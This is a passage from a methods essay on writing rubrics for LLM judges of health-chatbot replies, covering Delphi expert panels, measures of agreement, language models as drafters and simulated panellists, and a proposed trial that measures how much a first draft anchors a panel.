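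Huynh and colleagues attribute the problem to confirmation bias, in which early impressions carry over into later judgments. Autorubric's separate calls are also meant to prevent this. Separate questions usually helped in essay scoring too, but by less, and they made the match worse for a few criteria.

Examples were less dependable. On one essay task, Huynh and colleagues gave the judges additional context and three examples with high, medium and low scores. GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. In the instruction-following task, the examples made little difference to GPT-4o, perhaps because their questions differed from the ones it had to answer. An example for criterion C, about other medicines, should therefore show a reply that passes or fails that criterion, preferably one to a similar patient.

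The explanations attached to examples may matter more than the number of examples. When Huynh and colleagues cut a long set of scored essays to three, GPT-4o agreed less with people on two tasks where the essays came with explanations, and slightly more on one where they did not. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is only a hint. A Delphi panel already produces short explanations for its ratings, and the facilitator could try attaching some to the judge's examples.

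A more detailed rubric isn't always better. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics* (2025) cites work by Furuhashi and colleagues, who found that some rubric items are valid for human graders but don't help a model. Removing those items can improve the model's scoring. If the pharmacist's careful definition of "medicines" confuses the judge, the team can keep it in the panel's rubric and give the judge a shorter version.

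An LLM judge's instructions can be shorter than the panel's rubric and still keep all of the panel's decisions, if the verdicts still match. The team should settle the wording on one set of replies and keep the held-out set for the final check. Otherwise, someone who tries 20 versions of a criterion will probably find one that matches the held-out verdicts by luck.

### The limit set by expert disagreement

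No judge can match every expert when the experts disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the 22.5% rate of disagreement between HealthBench's physicians limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Almost all of their cases had exactly two physicians. If a judge matched both physicians whenever they agreed and one of them whenever they split, it would match a randomly chosen physician 77.5% + 11.25%, or about 89%, of the time. The remaining 11% would reflect the physicians' disagreements rather than errors by the judge.

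High percentage agreement can also mean very little. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would match a randomly chosen physician 77% of the time, about as often as two physicians matched each other. Researchers therefore use measures such as alpha and macro F1. With that share of "met" verdicts, the physicians' 22.5% disagreement corresponds to an alpha of only about 0.36 by the formula given earlier. OpenAI's own grader, based on GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.71 against physicians, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic.

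Choosing different physicians would hardly raise the limit. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Most disputes concerned borderline responses, which on another day a lenient physician might fail and a strict one might pass.

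The information in the patient's question made more difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. A team can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding details to its test questions, such as the patient's age and regular medication. Some questions should still leave these details out, because real patients do and criterion C exists to deal with that.

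Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, since none in the dataset graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If clinicians judging chatbot replies are similarly inconsistent, adding more clinicians will average out some of the noise. But if the clinicians consistently hold different priorities, a majority vote will hide their disagreement while giving the judge a clear target.

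Researchers often avoid the problem of split verdicts by dropping those cases. Han and Kim excluded ties between physicians, which left about 650 of their 799 HealthBench test cases. Every remaining case has a majority verdict, but the test is easier than real use because the tied cases include many of the borderline replies.

For the blood-pressure rubric, at least three clinicians should therefore judge each held-out pair. The team can report how often the judge matches them when they are unanimous and when they are split two to one. It can also leave out each clinician in turn and compare that clinician and the judge with the other two, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. If the judge disagrees with many unanimous verdicts, the rubric or its wording needs work. If it disagrees mainly with split verdicts, and about as often as the left-out clinician does, more rewording is unlikely to help,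 and the team would learn more by asking the clinicians why they disagreed.

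## Language models as drafters, summarisers and panellists

A team short of expert time can use a language model to draft the criteria, rewrite them between Delphi rounds or fill in the questionnaire in place of an expert. Each of these uses can strengthen or weaken an anchor, such as the first draft.

| Job | How it can add an anchor | How it can weaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Every panellist starts from the same fluent list | Drafts from several models replace one colleague's |
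| Summariser | The model's new wording becomes the starting text for the next round | A log can link every edit to a comment, so ignored objections are easier to spot |
| Panellist | The model's ratings shift the median that people see | Each run can start without a draft or any memory of earlier answers |

### Editing a model's draft

Experts often keep most of the criteria that a model drafts for them. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. GPT-5.5 proposed a Japanese version of each of the 1,030 criteria. A specialist physician could accept it, use a plain machine translation, write a new version or delete the criterion. The specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of criteria, used the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%.

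The specialists may have accepted the proposals because they were good. Two other physicians reviewed each criterion without knowing where its wording came from. At least one objected to 5.0% of the accepted proposals, 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations. Hisada and colleagues added this review partly because the specialists might have anchored on the draft. But the reviewers also read a finished text, so they could have anchored on it too.

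GPT-5.5 tended to add detail, making its substantive proposals about 15% longer than the translations. The physicians did the pruning, splitting and reweighting, partly because the instructions told the model to leave the weights alone. In all five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions at the final review, a Japanese term made the text look properly adapted. One named a Japanese institution that didn't offer the service in question.

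Reviewers may also make few edits because of their habits or the form they fill in. *CLR-voyance* (2026) describes two groups of clinicians who reviewed AI-generated rubrics. The spine specialists rewrote criteria they considered wrong, while the obesity specialists treated the rubric as a screening list. The interface didn't allow either group to change points.

Readable prose may discourage editing too. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) was a randomised trial in which people with relevant expertise edited research abstracts. When they didn't know the source, they changed human-written abstracts more than AI-written ones, often because they found the AI-written ones more readable. The difference disappeared when they knew the source. A facilitator should therefore disclose that a model wrote a draft, while still hiding a senior colleague's name.

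The closest controlled evidence on anchoring concerns labels rather than rubric criteria. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which moved the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. They worked no faster but felt more confident. None of these studies randomly assigned experts to edit a model's rubric or write their own first, so nobody knows how much closer to the model's draft the edited rubrics would be.

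The quality of model-written rubrics varies widely. In a test of 100 paired comparisons in *RubricBench* (2026), Gemini picked the better response 83% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54% with model-written ones, barely better than guessing. People using the model-written rubrics picked it only 61% of the time.

Shah and colleagues had better results with o3, an OpenAI model. For the last three versions of their note-writing system, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, or better (median tau of 0.42 to 0.46, against 0.38 to 0.43). The o3 rubrics had done worse on the first four versions. Shah and colleagues caution that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasising different things.

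An o3 rubric cost about two cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's, so a team can afford several drafts. These should come from different models, because five drafts from one model might all have the same gap. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that model-generated medical rubrics were too uniform and sometimes missed core points.

### Rewriting statements between rounds

A model that revises criteria after each round takes over some of the facilitator's power. Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two groups of 25, and both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% agreed with it.

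People revised the failed statements for one group. For the other, an AI system looked for references in the panellists' comments, summarised documents, retrieved relevant passages and drafted new wording. Two researchers who had helped develop the original statements checked its work. The panellists knew that the study was comparing the two methods, but not which one was used for their group.

| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
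|---|---|---|
| Passed in round one | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed after revision | 6 of 8 | 11 of 15 |
| Total passed | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

The AI system rescued 73% of failed statements and people rescued 75%, although Nello and colleagues conclude that the AI system rescued a greater proportion. The AI group gained more statements because more of its statements had failed in round one. AI did not cause those extra failures, since both groups had rated identical text in that round. The initial gap of seven statements also shows how much two randomly formed panels can differ, which makes the final gap of two hard to interpret.

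Agreement with one statement about safety monitoring rose from 7 of 16 panellists to 12 of 16 after the AI revised it. No group rated the original wording a second time, so the study can't separate the effect of the revision from that of answering again. Some statements might have passed without revision. Nello and colleagues conclude that AI substantially reduces manual work, but they didn't measure time or cost.

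Pass rates can't show whether the revisions preserved the statements' meaning or the minority's views. Suppose the emergency physician objects to criterion C, "asks which other medicines the patient takes", because questions can delay emergency care. A model could add "where appropriate". Everyone might accept that, but the new wording would leave out her reason and wouldn't specify when the LLM judge should treat asking as appropriate.

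In the RNA study, a reviewer deleted three AI-written sentences beginning with "However" as unnecessary. They may have been padding, but writers also usually put reservations in sentences like these. Nello and colleagues did not separately check whether dissenting panellists thought the new wording answered their objections.

Rewriting can also make a rubric harder for a judge to apply. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and the LLM judge fell by 15–20% when a model expanded experts' criteria with extra qualifiers and examples. Adding short, relevant examples raised agreement by 2–4%. *ResearchRubrics* suggests that the longer versions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

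The AI system in the RNA study produced a log that any facilitator could use, linking each edit to the comments and evidence behind it. A rubric team could send this log to the panel with the old and new wording side by side. Panellists could then restore the old wording, and those who had objected could say whether the revision addressed their objections.

### The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) used a language model as both drafter and respondent. Their method combines Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a small panel of senior experts and a human facilitator. The experts rate each item and explain their rating in a single round, so it lacks Delphi's usual feedback and repeated answering.

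In the first test, Gemini tried to reproduce 40 conclusions from six published consensus documents on subjects such as concussion and high blood pressure. It fully matched 38, or 95%, though the figure in the paper's discussion section is 84% of 32 items. Speed and Metwally told Gemini to use only sources that predated each document. That instruction can't remove the published conclusions from Gemini's training data, so it may have recalled some of them.

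Gemini and six sleep specialists then separately answered 20 questions about chronic insomnia. Gemini agreed with most of the specialists on 19. On the other question, Gemini endorsed a class of sleeping drugs without reservation, while the specialists worried about the long-term evidence. Unlike the specialists, Gemini never argued from experience or practical constraints.

Speed and Metwally ran two panels of six experts on exercise training. The endurance panel reached consensus on 92.3% of 143 items, and Speed and Metwally counted consensus on all 159 of the strength panel's items. But 94 of those 159 were "conditional consensus", meaning that the ratings varied but the facilitator judged that the experts' explanations specified compatible conditions. Like splitting criterion C according to whether the patient has warning signs, this can preserve useful exceptions, but it also lets one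 person declare a divided vote a consensus.

These tests don't show whether Gemini anchored the experts. It helped the facilitator write the exercise questionnaires, so it may have influenced which topics the experts considered. The endurance questionnaire left 36 spaces for experts to add alternatives, but no panel worked from a questionnaire written without AI.

### Simulated panels

A model can also replace all the experts. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) repeated a Delphi in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about the future of AI in pathology. They collected answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in mid-2024, so all three models are now old.

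Each simulated panel was one model answering every question five times, with no feedback. It reached consensus on a question if the middle half of its ratings fell within one point on a seven-point scale. The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The experts had reached consensus on 78.3% of the questions, and every model reached consensus on a larger share at every temperature.

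| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 89.4% | 90.0% |

At temperature 0, output is nearly deterministic, and every model reached consensus on every question for which it gave enough ratings to check. GPT-3.5 scored 83.3% because it gave no usable ratings for the other 30 questions. The procedure is like asking one pathologist the same question five times, so it tests consistency rather than agreement between experts.

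The models' ratings were consistent but didn't always match the experts'. At temperature 0, Llama 3's ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1% of the questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that a model's consistency is not evidence of validity, and that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used newer models and real feedback. They gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 five expert roles each, such as malware analyst and compliance officer. Between rounds, each panel received numbers and arguments. On questions about ransomware, feedback reduced the average difference between roles played by the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points. The difference between models playing the same role barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4 points. A team that ran only one model would have missed the larger disagreement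 between models.

In a task closer to weighting a rubric, Khan and Prithula's *PSI-Delphi* asked Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 how strongly education rules should protect six things, including students, data and institutions. The models gave each a weight from 5 to 10. They reportedly agreed almost perfectly in round one, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92. After seeing the averages and one another's reasons, they agreed exactly on the weights for four of the six.

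The first-round agreement was probably lower than published. When one model explained its changes, it gave starting weights that differ from the published ones for five of the six items. The mismatch would make sense if someone had entered that model's weights in order of size instead of under the right items. With the weights from the explanations, the correlation is about 0.75. If those weights are right, the averages sent to the models were wrong too. For the institutions item, the model moved from 7 to 5.5, exactly the average it had seen, but the correct average would have been about 6.2.

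Agreement between similar models is weak evidence because they can share the same mistakes. Suppose *n* panellists are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent panellists:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

Five panellists with a correlation of 0.2 between them are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. At 0.8, five are equivalent to 1.2, and a thousand to no more than 1.25. Giving one model five job titles may do little to lower the correlation.

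*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) found that simulated groups can agree on wrong answers. Shao recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each AI agent one participant's initial answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for a DeepSeek model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. When Shao reworded the puzzle, the reasoning agents agreed in 98.7% of all 100 groups, and in 74.0% they agreed on a wrong answer.

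These groups chatted openly, unlike a Delphi panel, and the puzzle had a correct solution. In a small test with five groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents kept to their assigned opinions more than people did. Weighting criteria is more like the ethics discussion than the puzzle, so a simulated panel might also exaggerate how divided the clinicians would be.

Simulated panels can still be accurate when they have good evidence. Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict how well AI agents would do on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically off by about 5 or 6 percentage points. But those questions, unlike a rubric's weights, had known answers.

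### Using models without giving them a vote

Models are well suited to testing a questionnaire before it reaches the experts. One question in the ransomware study listed both the chance that a victim pays and the amount paid by those who do. It asked only for the amount, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started by multiplying the two figures. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem in the models' written reasoning and clarified the question. GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6% of the human median.

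A facilitator could run the same check on "How important is criterion C?" Some simulated clinicians might consider all patients, and others only those without warning signs. Their explanations would reveal the ambiguity in minutes, before it used up a round of real clinicians' time. Repeating the check after each rewording takes little effort, and a fresh run isn't anchored on earlier answers.

The clinicians would write their own criteria first. Models from three companies would then each draft a rubric from the patient's message alone, without seeing the clinic head's version. The facilitator would show the new suggestions, labelled as model-written, to the clinicians, who would decide which to keep and how to weight them.

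The panel's median should exclude the models' own ratings. If the clinicians rate criterion C 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, the median is 7. Adding five runs of one model that all rate it 5 would lower the median to 5, and the clinicians would see that number as the view of a panel of ten.

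## How to measure the pull of the first draft

The simplest way to look for a draft's influence is to count how many of its items survive. Several teams that used Delphi panels to write evaluation criteria have published enough detail for this count. Nearly everything in their final lists was already in their drafts, which could mean either that the drafts were good or that the panels anchored on them.

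### Survival in published panels

Liao, Li and colleagues, in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drafted 34 detailed indicators for judging health chatbots and asked 16 experts to rate them. Valdivia and Burelli (2025), in *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI*, took 23 dimensions of story quality from a literature review and asked ten experts how important each was, partly to decide what an LLM judge of game stories should look for. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, presented a panel of Delphi specialists with 65 items for a guideline on reporting Delphi studies.

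The fourth panel wrote a rubric that an LLM judge has since used. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how nine people adapted an older rubric for doctors' notes into PDSQI-9, a rubric for scoring AI-written summaries of patient records.

| Panel | In the draft | Dropped | Merged into others | Added | Reworded | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
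| Health-chatbot index | 34 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 28 |
| Story quality (one round only) | 23 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None reported | 25 |
| Delphi reporting guideline | 65 | 27 | 0 | 0 | Some, number not given | 38 |
| PDSQI-9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Definitions throughout | 9 |

The four final lists contain 100 items, and 95 of them come from the drafts. These panels aren't a representative sample, but people working alone with a model's criteria also tend to keep them. The practitioners in Chopra and colleagues' study seldom deleted a suggested criterion while checking the list, and the ones they deleted were too specific, redundant or overlapping.

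Survival rates also depend on the rules for keeping an item. Niederberger and colleagues accepted an item only if at least 75% of the panel gave it one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale, and 38 of the 65 draft items (58%) survived. If they had required only half the panel, 53 items (82%) would have survived. Of the 38 accepted items, 21 passed in round one and the panel never rated them again, so later rounds couldn't have corrected any anchoring on them.

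In the chatbot study, the ratings hardly determined what stayed. Each indicator was supposed to have a mean of at least 3.5 out of 5 for importance, feasibility and sensitivity, without too wide a spread. All seven indicators that Liao and colleagues removed met this rule. Six other entries, including four of the broader headings, failed it because the experts disagreed about their feasibility, but stayed for round two. Liao and colleagues removed "data and system security" despite its mean importance of 4.94, and kept "diagnostic ability for complex diseases", which had the lowest mean importance on the list, 4.20. The team that wrote the draft made these decisions, and may have had good reasons for them, since the experts had also sent in 33 written suggestions.

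The chatbot panel rated almost everything as important but agreed little on the order. Kendall's *W* for importance, which is 1 when rankings are identical, was 0.20 in the first round and 0.13 in the second. Most ratings were close to 5, so there was little difference to rank by.

An LLM judge's agreement with physicians on PDSQI-9 doesn't show whether the rubric's inherited criteria were the right ones. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini with the median scores of seven physicians on 40 summaries and found an intraclass correlation of 0.818. The judge and the physicians both used PDSQI-9, so if the older rubric had led the panel to overlook an important quality, neither would have scored it.

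### Two explanations for high survival

The share of draft criteria that survive doesn't show how much the draft influenced the final rubric. Suppose a draft of the blood-pressure rubric has ten criteria and eight survive. Survival is 80% whether the clinicians would have written all eight without the draft or only four of them. In the first case, the draft saved them time without changing the rubric. In the second, it led them to include four criteria they wouldn't have written themselves.

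Low survival is also ambiguous. The Delphi specialists rejected 27 items but added none, so every item in the final guideline came from the organisers' draft. The organisers had based that draft on two systematic reviews, so it may have been complete, but a panel can also cut many items from a list without noticing what is missing.

If panels keep items on their merits, panels that start from different drafts should end up with similar rubrics. If they anchor on the draft, each panel's rubric should resemble the draft it started from.

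### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure this kind of influence for numerical estimates. One group, the calibration group, made its estimates without seeing an anchor. Others first judged whether the true value was higher or lower than a given number, then made their own estimates. For a rubric weight, the anchoring index compares panels that received different drafts:

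index = (final mean with draft A − final mean with draft B) / (weight in draft A − weight in draft B).

Suppose draft A gives criterion C, "asks which other medicines the patient takes", a weight of 9, and draft B gives it a weight of 3. As in the averaging model, the clinicians' private weights average 5 and the draft's pull is 0.3. The panel with draft A again ends at 6.2, and the panel with draft B ends at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. The panels end 1.8 points apart and the drafts are 6 points apart, so the index is 1.8 / 6 = 0.3.

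The private average adds 3.5 to both results, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The organisers therefore don't need to know what the clinicians privately thought, as long as the two panels are alike on average. An index of 0 means the choice of draft made no difference, and an index of 1 means the panels reproduced their drafts. At 0.3, if two colleagues would have drafted weights 6 points apart, the choice of who writes the draft would shift the panel's result by 1.8 points.

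The index measures the draft's total effect, including any that comes from panellists reasonably trusting a colleague. In an experiment, though, panels are randomly assigned to see a draft weight of 9 or 3, so the number they see doesn't indicate the right weight. Even if each panellist behaves sensibly, the rubric still depends on that random assignment.

A panel without a draft shows whether high and low drafts pull equally hard. Say the final means are 6.2 with draft A, 5 with draft B and 5 with no draft. The index is 0.2, but the high draft moved its panel 0.3 of the way from the no-draft mean to the draft's value, and the low draft had no effect. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives this one-sided version of the index, which divides the distance between the anchored and unanchored groups' estimates by the distance between the anchor and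 the unanchored group's estimate. That study had no unanchored estimates of how common foodborne disease was, so it used an official figure. Rubric weights have no official figure, so a trial needs people who haven't seen a draft.

The same formula works for whether a criterion is in the final rubric, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Suppose only draft A includes "suggests a follow-up appointment". Eight of ten panels given draft A keep it, and five of ten panels given draft B add it themselves. The index is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0), or 0.3. The criterion's 80% survival rate alone would make the draft look much more influential.

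### Whether rounds reduce the pull

Delphi rounds reduce anchoring only if the index falls between the first and last rounds. A smaller spread of ratings isn't evidence of this, as the averaging model illustrates. The table compares two ways the clinicians might respond to feedback, with drafts of 9 and 3 as before. In the first, each clinician moves 0.4 of the way from their last answer to the group's mean. In the second, each clinician moves 0.4 of the way from their private weight to the group's mean every time.

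| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from the last answer: spread | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Starting from the last answer: index | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Starting from the private weight: spread | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Starting from the private weight: index | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The panels in the first two rows end with a smaller spread (standard deviation) than the other panels, but only the other panels lose most of the draft's pull. Real panels probably fall in between, and finding out where would require a trial.

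### The search for a direct test

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have given similar panels different drafts of a rubric for an LLM judge. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and the medical database PubMed found none, but so few searches could have missed one.

The closest experiment is Brookes and colleagues' trial of question order, in which the two halves of the sample would have kept partly different outcomes. They focused on the first round to keep feedback from complicating the comparison, then combined the two halves to decide which outcomes to keep. The trial therefore shows that presentation affects the first ratings, but not whether two separate panels would have converged in later rounds.

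In the feedback trials described earlier, also by Brookes and colleagues, the organisers varied what people saw between rounds, but everyone in a study started from the same list.

Research on individuals gives good reason to expect a first draft to exert some pull. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high and low anchors typically moved people's answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart, and the effect remained large after correction for publication bias. It was weaker when the anchor was a random number and when people had incentives or help to resist it. A colleague's proposed weight is more like advice than a random number, so its pull may be relatively strong. But the results varied enormously between studies, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular panel.

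### A trial with two drafts

A trial for the blood-pressure rubric could work like this.

1. A calibration group of clinicians writes criteria and weights without seeing a draft, then takes no further part.
2. Three other clinicians compare 100 pairs of replies and choose the better reply in each pair, without using a rubric. The organisers keep these verdicts hidden until the panels have finished.
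3. The organisers write two drafts that differ in the ways shown in the table below.
4. They randomly assign clinicians to panels, with a similar mix of professions in each. They then randomly assign each panel to draft A, draft B or an open first round.
5. They also randomly decide whether each panel is anonymous or named and whether it receives statistical or reasons feedback. Each facilitator runs panels of every kind from the same script.
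6. Every panel weights its criteria three times, with feedback in between, and the organisers save all the ratings.
7. An LLM judge scores the 100 pairs with each panel's final rubric.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for C, other medicines | 7 | 3 |
| Weight for D, plain language | 3 | 7 |
| Weak criterion | "Is at least 200 words long" | "Repeats the patient's readings" |
| Sound criterion missing from the other draft | "Suggests a follow-up appointment" | "Explains how to repeat the reading" |

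The weights of 7 and 3 are less extreme than the 9 and 3 used earlier. Jacowitz and Kahneman set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the calibration group's answers, so that each was high or low but within the range people had given. For the nine private weights in the averaging model, those percentiles are about 3 and 7. (The table assumes that private weights for D have a similar range.)

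Each draft gives one criterion a high weight and the other a low weight, so a panel that rates everything generously doesn't look anchored. Criteria A and B have the same weights in both drafts and act as controls. If the panels with draft A also weight these criteria differently from the other panels, something besides the drafts differs between the panels. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control. Before testing whether an AI system's later research ideas were better, they adjusted for the change in ratings of an idea that people had seen both times.

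The planted weak criteria test whether panels examine what they are given. Before the trial, the organisers should check on a separate set of graded replies that the better reply doesn't score higher on either criterion. If panels keep a weak criterion much more often when it was in their draft, the draft has made the rubric worse. A difference in the weight for C can't show this by itself.

Two people who don't know which panel wrote which list should match the open-round panels' criteria to those in the drafts. Otherwise an organiser who expects anchoring might count "mentions seeing a doctor soon" as matching a criterion about follow-up appointments for one panel but not for another.

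Panels that receive a draft shouldn't write down their own weights first, because doing so may protect them from the draft's pull. The organisers would find those weights useful, but the calibration group already provides a baseline. A fourth set of panels could test for this protection by privately recording their criteria and weights before seeing draft A or B. If their index were clearly lower than that of the other panels given a draft, it would be the first direct evidence that writing down criteria and weights privately protects a rubric panel.

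### What the held-out replies add

An anchored rubric may still judge replies well. With the other weights as originally drafted, the reply that leaves out the warning signs wins if C's weight is above 6. When the two panels start with draft weights of 9 and 3 for C, they end with 6.2 and 4.4, and their judges prefer different replies. When they start with 7 and 3, they end with 5.6 and 4.4, and both judges prefer the reply with the warning signs. The index is 0.3 in both cases, although the judges disagree only in the first.

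The organisers should therefore report, alongside the index, how often the judge using each panel's rubric matches the clinicians' verdicts. If rubrics from draft A and draft B do equally well, the pull hardly matters for this chatbot. If one set does worse, the starting draft has affected the judge's accuracy.

Han and Kim's study of rubric edits is a good model for this part of the trial. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before scoring anything, and they extracted the human ratings for their test material only after finalising the rubrics and the sample. They also decided in advance how large a change in agreement between judges would count as an effect. A Delphi trial needs the same precautions because it compares so many criteria, rounds and subgroups that some will differ by chance.

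Han and Kim also kept all the material from each article or conversation in either the development set or the test set. The blood-pressure trial should do the same with all the replies to each patient's question. If the panels discuss one reply to a question and the judge is later tested on another, the test is easier than one that uses new questions.

### Why the panel is the unit of analysis

A trial with one panel per draft would prove very little, even with many people on each panel. Panellists see one another's answers, and one persuasive pharmacist can sway the whole panel, so nine clinicians on a panel don't provide nine independent results.

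Suppose two panels of nine receive the same draft and end up 0.6 points apart. After three rounds in the averaging model, the standard deviation within each panel is only 0.44. The difference between the panels would be significant (p < 0.02) in a standard test that treated the 18 ratings as independent, although the draft can't have caused it. Convergence makes such false positives more likely because it reduces the spread within each panel without adding more panels.

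The analysis should therefore use one result per panel, so the trial needs many people. Suppose the final means of panels with the same draft have a standard deviation of 0.8. With drafts of 7 and 3 and a pull of 0.3, the expected difference is 1.2 points. The trial would need about nine panels per draft to have at least an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With nine clinicians per panel, that makes 162 people, and adding nine open-round panels would bring the total to 243. Smaller panels would need fewer people, but their means would vary more.

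Testing whether anonymity or feedback with reasons weakens the pull would need far more panels than detecting the pull itself, because the organisers would have to compare two differences, each with its own error. They would need roughly four times as many panels even if anonymity removed the pull completely, and about 16 times as many if it only halved the pull. A first trial should therefore skip the random assignment in step 5, make every panel anonymous, give them all the same feedback and vary only the draft.

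Scoring the replies costs little. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for nearly 130,000 judge requests. Expert time is harder to get. If each comparison takes a clinician five minutes, three clinicians who each judge 100 pairs will spend 25 hours in total, and the panels take much longer.

### Checks for a team with one panel

Few teams writing a rubric can recruit 18 panels. The checks below are proposals that no study described here has tried on a rubric panel.

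| What the team does | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Compares the final criteria with lists that panellists wrote before seeing the draft | Whether the draft's own contributions were useful reminders or padding |
| Gives each half of the panel different draft weights for the first rating | Whether later rounds reduce the pull |
| Plants a weak criterion and removes it after the last round | Whether a panel that rejects it would notice subtler faults |
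| Asks two clinicians who haven't seen the draft to write criteria at the end | Whether the two are typical |
| Scores held-out replies with the panel's private weights and with its final ones | Which weights are better, unless experts have graded the replies |

If the team has saved the panellists' private lists, comparing them with the final rubric takes little extra work. Suppose eight of the draft's criteria survive, and five of those were already on at least one private list. The other three came only from the draft. The team can test those three on graded replies to see whether each one favours the replies clinicians prefer. If removing a criterion makes no difference to the judge's accuracy, and nobody can describe a reply that it would help to score, the team can drop it.

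Giving half the panel a high draft weight and the other half a low one provides an early version of the anchoring index. Each panellist counts as an independent result because they haven't yet seen one another's ratings. But with six panellists and one criterion, the estimate is nearly useless, because the expected difference of 1.2 points is hardly larger than its standard error of about 1. The team should split the weights for every criterion, giving each half of the panel high weights for some and low weights for others, and average the results. The opposite pulls also tend to cancel out in the panel's first median.

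The team should tell panellists at the start that the materials may contain test items, and identify them afterwards. Otherwise, panellists who discover a planted criterion may stop trusting the facilitator's summaries.

A team that has private weights might also calculate how far the panel moved towards the draft. If the private mean for C was 5, the draft gave it 9 and the panel ended at 6.2, the panel moved 0.3 of the way. With only one draft, however, the team can't tell from this number whether the cause was anchoring, because a good argument for raising C, such as the pharmacist's point about ibuprofen, could have moved the panel just as far. The team can still use the number to find criteria to discuss again, namely those whose weights moved a long way towards the draft without anyone giving a reason.
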